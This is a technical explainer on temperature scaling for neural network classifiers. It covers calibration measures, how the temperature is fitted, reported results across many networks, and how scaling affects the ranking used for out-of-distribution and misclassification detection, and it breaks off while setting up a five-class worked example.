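# Temperature Scaling: Its Effects on Calibration, Out-of-Distribution Detection and Misclassification Detection

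## What are temperature scaling, calibration and the two detection tasks?

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of a trained classifier without retraining it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or documents, into a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier also gives each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the answer is right. This number is often too high. Temperature scaling corrects it by dividing the network's raw outputs by one positive constant, the temperature. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they tested it on image and text classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same one-number adjustment to test whether two-class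 forecasts varied too much or too little.

A confidence score can also help detect inputs unlike the network's training data and predictions that are likely to be wrong. If the score drops in these cases, a user can set a threshold and send the doubtful ones to a person. Researchers disagree about whether temperature scaling improves this detection. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) combined a very high temperature with a small change to each image, and in one test cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling did not help detect mistakes. But in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah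 and El-Yaniv (2023) measured 523 image classifiers and found that it usually improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones. The method is often said to help with unfamiliar inputs but not with mistakes, and checking this claim requires exact definitions.

### Logits, the softmax and the temperature

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cat, dog and fox, and for one picture it produces the scores 3, 2 and 0. These raw scores are logits. They can be any real numbers, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

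pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47, so the probabilities are 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for fox. The network predicts cat. The probability of the predicted class, 0.705, is called the maximum softmax probability and is the usual confidence score.

The confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change it, because the extra factor of exp(10) cancels. Cat leads dog by 1 and fox by 3, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−1) + exp(−3)). Each of these leads is called a logit gap. The smallest gap, to the runner-up, is 1, and the mean gap is 2.

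Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| T = 1 (unchanged) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| T = 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. As T grows without limit, all three probabilities approach one third, and as T shrinks towards zero, the probability of cat approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro show that, for any single input, raising T spreads out the distribution by practically every reasonable measure, and the top probability can only fall. They also point out that temperature scaling can be done without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

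Readers may know temperature as a chatbot setting, which uses the same formula. A language model draws its next word at random from the probabilities, and users choose the temperature by hand. Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide from a company that sells such models, defines it as a number that tunes the degree of randomness. A classifier always returns its top class, which is the same at any temperature, so T, which is fitted on labelled examples, changes only the confidence attached to that answer.

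### Calibration

A network is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the example of Guo and colleagues, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of many predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and cannot match a confidence strictly between 0 and 1. A network is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and correcting this usually requires a temperature above 1. If its average confidence is below its accuracy, the network is underconfident and the right temperature is typically below 1.

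Guo and colleagues assume that the data used for the adjustment and the data the network is given afterwards come from the same distribution as the training data. Calibration on that distribution doesn't guarantee calibration on other data. If the cat, dog and fox network is shown a picture of an apple, every answer it can give is wrong, so any confidence is too high.

### Two detection tasks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that don't belong to any of the classes a classifier was trained on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe it this way in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for the task. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that include airplane, truck and dog, a picture of an apple or a mountain is out of distribution. A blurred photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution, because dog is one of the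 classes and only the look of the picture has changed. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive cases and out-of-distribution inputs as negative cases.

Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, involves only inputs from the classes the model was trained on. Zhu and colleagues define it as using confidence to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, with correct predictions as the positive cases and incorrect ones as the negative cases. It is used in selective classification, where the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and refers the remaining inputs elsewhere.

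The same input can have opposite labels in the two tasks. If the network mistakes a dog for a fox, the picture is positive for OOD detection, because dogs are familiar, and negative for misclassification detection, because the answer is wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) distinguish an "outlier label", which doesn't depend on the classifier's answer, from a "failure label", which depends on it entirely. They point out that a method that alters the classifier also changes which predictions are wrong, and therefore the labels used to test misclassification detection. An inaccurate network may score well because many of its mistakes are easy to spot. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it leaves the predictions, and therefore the mistakes, unchanged.

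In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the maximum softmax probability as a score for both tasks. They used ordinary trained networks with no temperature applied and checked whether the score was higher on positive cases than on negative ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that was still hard to beat with later methods.

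Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A selection of their results:

| Network trained on | Negative cases | AUROC | Mean confidence on negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Its own mistakes | 97% | 86% |
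| CIFAR-10 | Its own mistakes | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Its own mistakes | 87% | 66% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Newspaper text (part-of-speech tagging) | Weblog text | 61% | 93% |

The digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, which is absurd as a probability. Yet it still scored a real digit above the noise about nine times in ten. A confidence score can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful for ranking inputs. The approach worked less well in the weblog row, where the text was unusually close to the newspaper text in the training set and the score did only a little better than guessing.

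### Measuring calibration and ranking

Six predictions are enough to see how the standard measures work.

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

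ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins; with six predictions, bins of width 0.2 will do. The three predictions above 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.23. The other three have an average confidence of 0.70 and the same accuracy, a gap of 0.03. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.13.

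AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Four right answers and two wrong ones make eight such pairs. The wrong answer at 0.65 is below all four right answers, and the wrong answer at 0.90 is below only one, so five of the eight pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.625. Squaring all six confidences would raise the ECE to 0.25 but leave the AUROC unchanged, because squaring keeps the order.

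FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of negative cases accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the positive cases. With only four right answers, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 0.70. One of the two wrong answers is also accepted, so the FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95, unlike AUROC, depends on which group is labelled positive. Zhang and colleagues label unfamiliar inputs positive, while Liang and colleagues label familiar ones positive. Taken literally, FPR95 under Zhang and colleagues' labels is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar when it correctly flags 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats unfamiliar inputs as positive for AUROC but uses the familiar data to set the FPR95 threshold. Two FPR95 figures are comparable only if both thresholds are set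 to correctly identify 95% of the same group.

The remaining measure comes from selective classification. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give an example from CIFAR-100 in which the risk was about 29% when the network answered everything and about 6% when it answered only the more confident half. They proposed the area under this risk-coverage curve, AURC, to summarize the trade-off between risk and coverage. For the six predictions, answering only the most confident gives a risk of 0, answering the top two gives 1/2, and adding the rest one at a time gives 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3. The average of these risks, 0.27, is the AURC. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and have an AURC of 0.09. The difference,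 0.18, is the excess AURC, or E-AURC.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence. The toy example supports this, since the single mistake at 0.90 accounts for 0.24 of the 0.27. Subtracting the perfect score to get E-AURC does not remove the influence of accuracy. Galil and colleagues consider two networks that give every input the same confidence, so neither can rank inputs, and find an E-AURC of 0.318 at 20% accuracy and 0.178 at 80%. Jaeger and colleagues nonetheless recommend AURC as the main measure for failure detection because it counts accuracy and ranking together. The dispute matters less than usual for temperature scaling because accuracy stays fixed, so any change in AURC must come from the ranking. The weight on confident errors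 still affects the size of that change.

### A calibrated model that cannot rank, and the reverse

Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. They use these models to show how much calibration and ranking can differ in quality.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Confidence | Always 0.95 | 0.6 when right, 0.4 when wrong |
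| ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the 5% that are wrong have the same confidence as the rest. Model B's confidence is off by 0.4 on every prediction. It is 0.6 instead of 1 for right answers, and 0.4 instead of 0 for wrong ones. An investor who ignores every answer with a confidence of 0.4 will therefore never act on a wrong forecast, but will have forecasts for only 40% of stocks.

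A has the better AURC, at 0.05. Geifman and colleagues' formula for a perfect ranking at 40% accuracy gives B an AURC of about 0.23. Galil and colleagues report 0.12, which does not match that formula but is still worse than A's score. B has the ideal E-AURC of 0. Which model is better depends on the task. A forecaster who must give a probability every day and can never abstain has no use for B's ranking, and Galil and colleagues acknowledge that ECE is the more sensible measure in that case.

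Model B's fault is also easier to fix. Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would calibrate it without changing its ranking. No such replacement can fix Model A's fault, because Model A assigns every input the same number, and any rule that uses only that number will also give every input the same result.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) observes that calibration studies usually report ECE without a risk-coverage analysis, while selective prediction studies report AURC without checking whether the confidences are calibrated. A method's effect on the property left unmeasured can therefore easily go unnoticed.

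### Order within an input and order across inputs

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number. This never changes how the classes rank within one input, such as cat above dog above fox, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, among all methods that recalibrate by applying a linear transformation to the logits, only temperature scaling is guaranteed never to change a prediction.

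Temperature scaling can change how pictures rank against each other by confidence, even though it preserves the order of the classes within each picture. Suppose the cat picture above has a confidence of 0.705 and a second picture has 0.690. A higher temperature lowers both numbers, but by amounts that depend on all the logits of each picture, so the second picture may end up with the higher confidence. Because the predictions stay fixed, temperature scaling can change the AUROC, FPR95 or AURC of the maximum softmax probability only by reordering inputs in this way.

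## How is the temperature chosen, and how much calibration error does it remove?

Engineers choose the temperature by fitting it to labelled examples not used in training. The fit takes a fraction of a second and, for many networks, removes most of the calibration error. How much it removes depends on the network, the labels, and whether later inputs resemble the examples used for the fit.

### From Platt scaling to one temperature

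The method descends from a correction for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. Platt (1999) trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. For a two-class network with a single logit z, Platt scaling gives the positive class the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + c)))

The fit sets only a and c and does not change the network. The multiplier a scales the logits, and the offset c shifts all predictions towards one of the classes.

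Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to many classes in three ways. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus an offset. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Temperature scaling uses the same multiplier, 1/T, for every class and no offsets. For a network with 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 numbers to fit, vector scaling has 200 and temperature scaling has one. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and c = 0, where z is the difference between the two logits.

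### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Set aside labelled examples that the network was not trained on. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for fitting T and 10,000 for the final test. The fitting set can be the same one that engineers use to tune training settings.
3. Run the network once on each held-out example and store the logits with the true label.
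4. Find the T that minimises the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on these examples.
5. Divide all later logits by this T, and measure calibration on the separate test set.

The quantity in step 4 is

NLL(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(T)

where pᵢ(T) is the probability that the scaled network gives to the true class of example i. An example costs 0.22 if its true class has a probability of 0.8, and 4.6 if that probability is 0.01, so confident mistakes are expensive. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard solver to find the minimum.

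Networks usually train on this same loss, but T = 1 still isn't the best value. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising confidence. Late in training, a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 became less well calibrated and its NLL on test images got worse, even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Mattei and Loureiro point out that a single number fitted on fresh data is much less likely to overfit, but they add that theoretical work on very large models gives a more complicated picture of what causes overconfidence.

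### The condition at the best temperature

The mathematics is simpler with b = 1/T. For one example with true class y, the loss is

−log p_y = −b·z_y + log Σₖ exp(b·zₖ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to b is −z_y. The derivative of the second is Σₖ pₖzₖ, the average of the logits weighted by the scaled probabilities, or the expected logit. At the minimum the derivatives of all n examples add up to zero, which gives

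(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ,yᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖzᵢₖ

The best temperature makes the average logit of the true class equal to the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities.

Differentiating again gives Σₖ pₖzₖ² − (Σₖ pₖzₖ)² for each example. This is the variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, and a variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in b. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and a descent solver can't get stuck at a worse one. The loss is not convex in T, but this still holds because each T corresponds to exactly one b.

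To illustrate the condition, suppose a network gives each of ten held-out pictures the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. Six of the pictures are cats, two are dogs and two are foxes. The network always predicts cat, so its accuracy is 0.6. The average logit of the true class is (6×3 + 2×2 + 2×0)/10 = 2.2.

| T | Expected logit | NLL | Confidence | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
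| 1 | 2.64 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 1.55 | 2.43 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

At T = 1 the network is overconfident. It puts too much probability on cat, which has the highest logit, so the expected logit of 2.64 is above the true classes' average of 2.2. Raising T moves probability to the classes with lower logits, which lowers the expected logit until it matches that average at about T = 2.5. In an underconfident network the expected logit is typically too low, and T must be below 1 to raise it.

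Guo and colleagues derive the same condition from entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are. Among all probability assignments that satisfy the condition on the held-out examples, temperature scaling gives the one with the greatest entropy.

The fit breaks down if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit would make every prediction certain. Complete certainty is correct if the task has no uncertainty, but more often the held-out set is too small. They suggest forbidding values of T below 1 or adding a mild penalty to the loss. The first remedy also prevents the fit from correcting a network that really is underconfident.

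### Calibration error before and after scaling

Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and dataset. ECE fell in 18 of them. A selection:

| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 0.1653 | 0.0126 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0485 | 0.0202 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0460 | 0.0083 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs of 200 bird species | 0.0919 | 0.0185 |
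| ResNet-152 | ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 0.0548 | 0.0186 |
| Deep averaging network | 20 News (news articles in 20 categories) | 0.0802 | 0.0411 |
| Deep averaging network | Reuters (news articles in 8 categories) | 0.0085 | 0.0091 |

The number after a network's name is how many layers it has. Before temperature scaling, LeNet-5, a small, older network, was far better calibrated on CIFAR-100 than the 110-layer ResNet, although it made many more errors (45% against 28%). Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with weaker regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting).

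The more flexible corrections did no better on the image tasks as a whole, where most of the networks' miscalibration came from logits that were wrong by one common factor. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, vector scaling reached an ECE of 0.0132, about the same as temperature scaling, and its fitted multipliers were nearly equal across classes. Matrix scaling overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ECE to 0.2549. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, reached 0.0266 but changed so many predictions that the error rate rose from 28% to 35%.

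### Newer networks may need a temperature below 1

The table describes networks from 2017 and earlier, and newer networks cannot be assumed to be overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They fitted T on 20% of the ImageNet validation images and measured calibration on the rest. Several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated before any scaling, including vision transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches. These families also remained better calibrated than older ones after scaling, so their advantage was more than a better overall level of confidence.

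The amount of training data did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one network first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the trend had since reversed. It compared three older image networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and the newer ones were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021, but did little for a third design, the Swin Transformer. The paper does not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but lists network design, large-scale pretraining and training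 techniques such as data augmentation as candidates.

Underconfidence also occurs in older designs. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports it for a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 that classify brain tumours in MRI scans. The fitted temperature averaged 0.62. Scaling cut the ECE from about 0.066 to 0.020 for the transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the ResNet.

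A network's age or type is therefore a poor guide to its temperature. The same minimisation can give a temperature above or below 1, so it can be run without knowing in advance whether the network is overconfident.

### How scaling can raise the calibration error

In the table from Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling slightly raised the Reuters network's ECE, from 0.0085 to 0.0091, but improved its NLL on the same test articles from 0.102 to 0.0994. Galil and colleagues also found that scaling raised the ECE of some of their 523 ImageNet classifiers. They attribute this to the fit minimising NLL, since the T with the lowest NLL need not have the lowest ECE.

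The ten pictures of cats, dogs and foxes show how NLL and ECE can favor different temperatures. At T = 1.55 the confidence equals the accuracy, 0.60, so the ECE is zero. But the network gives fox a probability of only 0.09, although two of the ten pictures are foxes. This error increases the NLL but not the ECE, which measures calibration only for the predicted class. Increasing T to 2.5 raises the probability of fox to 0.15 and lowers the NLL, but it also lowers the confidence in cat to 0.51. If the network had originally produced the T = 1.55 probabilities, temperature scaling would have raised its ECE from 0 to 0.09.

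Minimising ECE directly would have its own problems. ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes, so the best T could change with the number of bins. ECE also doesn't reward informative forecasts. For example, the stock model had an ECE of 0 with a constant confidence of 0.95. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities.

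Mattei and Loureiro describe a compromise between the two called expectation consistency. It picks the T at which average confidence equals accuracy, which would be 1.55 for the ten pictures. They report that it performs about as well as minimising NLL in practice and better on some synthetic tasks.

For most networks, the disagreement is small compared with the improvement. It matters mainly for networks that were already well calibrated, such as the Reuters classifier, which had little error to remove. Guo and colleagues add that the choice of bins or the particular split of the data may have affected the Reuters result.

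### Calibration after a distribution shift

At the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit on the held-out examples. If later images are blurred or noisy, the network makes more mistakes, and the average logit of the true class usually falls relative to the others. The average expected logit may not fall by the same amount, so the two averages can become unequal while T stays fixed.

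Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling on image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They chose the temperature using clean images. They then applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They also ran tests on Criteo, a dataset of online advertising records, with increasing amounts of corruption.

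| Corrupted data | Median ECE, unscaled | Median ECE, scaled | Upper-quartile ECE, unscaled | Upper-quartile ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

Scaling still helped on the corrupted images, but much less than on clean ones. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the scaled network had an ECE of 0.180 or more, which is worse than the unscaled ResNet-110 on clean CIFAR-100. Scaling made calibration worse on Criteo. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave better calibration on the corrupted images, with upper-quartile ECEs of 0.110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 on ImageNet, but it takes ten times as much computation.

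These image networks were of an older kind that is typically overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that the newer networks, which start out underconfident, became better calibrated as corruption increased, up to a point, because a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. Scaling on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset this rise. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no scaling. Scaling still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on a newly collected ImageNet test set, but worsened it on a set of especially difficult photographs.

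A temperature above 1 often keeps some of its benefit after a distribution shift, because it lowers confidence and models tend to be overconfident on shifted inputs. A temperature below 1 raises confidence and can make calibration worse. An engineer could refit T with enough labelled examples from the new distribution, but often nobody knows that the inputs have changed or has labels for them.

### Corrections with more than one number

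Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for all classes, even if a network is overconfident about cats and underconfident about foxes. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single temperature can be too simple even in an idealised case, with a basic linear classifier and two classes whose features follow bell curves of different widths. The exact correction in this case includes the square of the logit, which no value of T can produce.

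Structured matrix scaling starts with temperature scaling and adds a separate multiplier and offset for each class, along with terms that let the logit of one class affect the probability of another. Penalties keep these additions close to zero when there are few held-out examples and weaken as the number grows. The penalties are meant to prevent the overfitting that made matrix scaling perform badly in tests by Guo and colleagues.

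Berta and colleagues compared the methods on 65 tabular datasets, using seven types of classifier and three splits of each dataset, for a total of 1,365 experiments. They measured the change in NLL and in the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Negative changes are improvements.

| Correction | Change in NLL | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
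| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |

When Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by NLL on each dataset, structured matrix scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin, while temperature scaling did not differ significantly from no correction. Berta and colleagues used their own software for the temperature scaling result. The original code from Guo and colleagues raised the NLL by 0.0278 on average, because its solver did not always reach the minimum. Guo and colleagues fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it.

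The advantage was much smaller for deep image networks. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the NLL by 0.602 and structured matrix scaling by 0.608. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where a full matrix would have had over a million entries, temperature scaling lowered it by 0.047 and structured vector scaling by 0.049. Only the small LeNet-5 gained a lot from the extra flexibility, which lowered its NLL on CIFAR-100 by 0.273, compared with 0.134 for temperature scaling. For the deep networks, a single temperature achieves nearly all of the improvement and, unlike structured matrix scaling, can't change a prediction.

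Hekler and colleagues also found that the results depend on the data. On ImageNet, two flexible methods that fit a curve to the confidences gave lower calibration error than temperature scaling for all six networks. On four sets of medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable.

### Labels on which people disagree

Every method described so far assumes that each example has one correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tested what happens when people disagree about the answer. If 60 of 100 people say that one sentence implies another and 40 say that it doesn't, a single label records only the majority view. A temperature fitted to such labels can leave the network more confident than the people were.

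Dogah used two datasets that keep people's individual answers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each of its ambiguous sentence pairs, which come from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. Annotators decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah tested three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language networks on each of the two ChaosNLI collections, for a total of nine configurations.

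For each configuration, Dogah fitted one temperature in the usual way, on held-out examples with single labels, and a second, "oracle" temperature to the human answers on half of the test set. He then compared the two on the other half, using the Brier score against the distribution of human answers.

The oracle temperature was higher than the usual one and gave a better Brier score in all nine configurations. On images, it was about 1.3 times the usual temperature and improved the score by only 0.003 on average. On language, it was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the usual temperature and improved the score by 0.079 on average. For BERT-large, the largest of the language networks, the Brier score on the SNLI pairs was 0.318 with the usual temperature and 0.265 with the oracle.

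Disagreement may not explain all of the language result. The oracle temperature had two other advantages, because Dogah fitted it by minimising the Brier score, the measure used in the comparison, and fitted it on pairs from ChaosNLI itself. The usual temperature came from a separate validation set, while ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous pairs, so the test also involved a distribution shift. This shift seems to have affected DistilBERT, the smallest language network, on the MNLI pairs. Its ECE was 0.241 with the usual temperature and 0.041 with the oracle, even though Dogah calculates ECE against the majority label, where disagreement among people should matter much less. All three language networks were also right on only 50% to 53% of the MNLI pairs. The image comparison is less confounded because both temperatures came from CIFAR-10 pictures, and the effect was small there.

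Dogah recommends collecting several labels per example and fitting T to their distribution, which requires no change to the network or to the single-number correction. Even one label per example could work if it came from a randomly chosen person, because over many examples the NLL would average out to the same value as with the full distribution. This does not hold for a majority vote, which removes the disagreement between people before T is fitted.

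## Does temperature scaling change the ranking of predictions?

T affects detection only if it changes how inputs rank by confidence, whether engineers fit it to single labels or to the answers of many people. The ranking can change only when there are three or more classes, because T then sets how much the runner-up class counts compared with lower-ranked classes.

### Confidence as a function of the logit gaps

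For one input, let gⱼ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest scaled logit gives the maximum softmax probability at temperature T:

s_T = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T))

The sum runs over every class except the predicted one, so each input to a network with K classes has K − 1 gaps. A class that ties with the predicted one adds 1 to the sum, while a class whose gap is many times larger than T adds almost nothing.

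### Two classes: the same order at every temperature

With two classes there is only one gap, and the formula becomes

s_T = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At any fixed T, a larger gap means a higher confidence. At T = 1, an input with a gap of 3 has a confidence of 0.953, and an input with a gap of 2 has 0.881. At T = 10, the confidences are 0.574 and 0.550. They are much closer together, but no positive T can reverse their order. Scaling can still greatly improve calibration.

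Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, prove the same result for conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one and chooses them by comparing each label's score with a threshold. They show that with two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of these scores across inputs.

The result applies to any yes/no classifier, such as a spam filter. It also applies to a language model that judges whether a proposed answer is true, if the score is the model's probability of "true", normalized over "true" and "false". That probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". A larger d gives a higher probability at every T, even when d is negative. Temperature scaling can therefore improve the calibration of these probabilities, but it cannot improve how well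 they rank true answers above false ones.

This holds only if the softmax runs over the two options alone. A language model normally computes its softmax over a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments. The probability of "true" in that larger softmax depends on thousands of logit differences, so changing T can reorder the answers.

### Three or more classes: a soft minimum of the gaps

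With more than two classes, a single quantity can stand in for all the gaps of an input:

m_T = −T log[ (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T) ]

If every gap were equal to m_T, the input would have the same confidence as it has now. Substituting m_T into the formula for the confidence gives

s_T = 1 / (1 + (K−1) exp(−m_T/T))

K and T are the same for all inputs, so ranking inputs by maximum softmax probability gives the same order as ranking them by m_T.

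The quantity m_T is a soft minimum, an average that gives more weight to smaller gaps, and the temperature controls how much more. At a low T, the term for the smallest gap makes up nearly the whole sum. With gaps of 1 and 3 and T = 0.1, the first term, exp(−10), is almost 500 million times the second, exp(−30). As T approaches zero, m_T tends to the smallest gap. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, derive the same limit from the softmax formula, showing that at a small T the confidence is approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the gap to the runner-up. This approximation ignores all classes except the top two.

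When T is high, each term exp(−gⱼ/T) is close to 1 − gⱼ/T, so the average of the terms is close to 1 − ḡ/T, where ḡ is the mean gap. As T grows, m_T therefore tends to ḡ. (A more exact expansion also includes the spread of the gaps.) The mean gap is the largest logit minus the average of all the others, so the runner-up has the same weight in it as the least likely class.

Between these limits m_T never decreases as T rises, and it stays within a known range:

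smallest gap ≤ m_T ≤ smallest gap + T log(K−1)

If one input's smallest gap exceeds another's by more than T log(K−1), the first input ranks higher at temperature T, whatever the remaining gaps are. At T = 1 this margin is 1.4 for five classes, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. In a network with many classes, the classes behind the runner-up can therefore affect the ranking even before any scaling, and changing T can reorder inputs whose smallest gaps are further apart.

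### Four inputs at three temperatures

A made-up example with five classes shows how the same change in temperature can help one detection task and harm the other. Inputs P, Q and R belong to familiar classes, and input U is unfamiliar. The network classifies P and Q correctly but R incorrectly.

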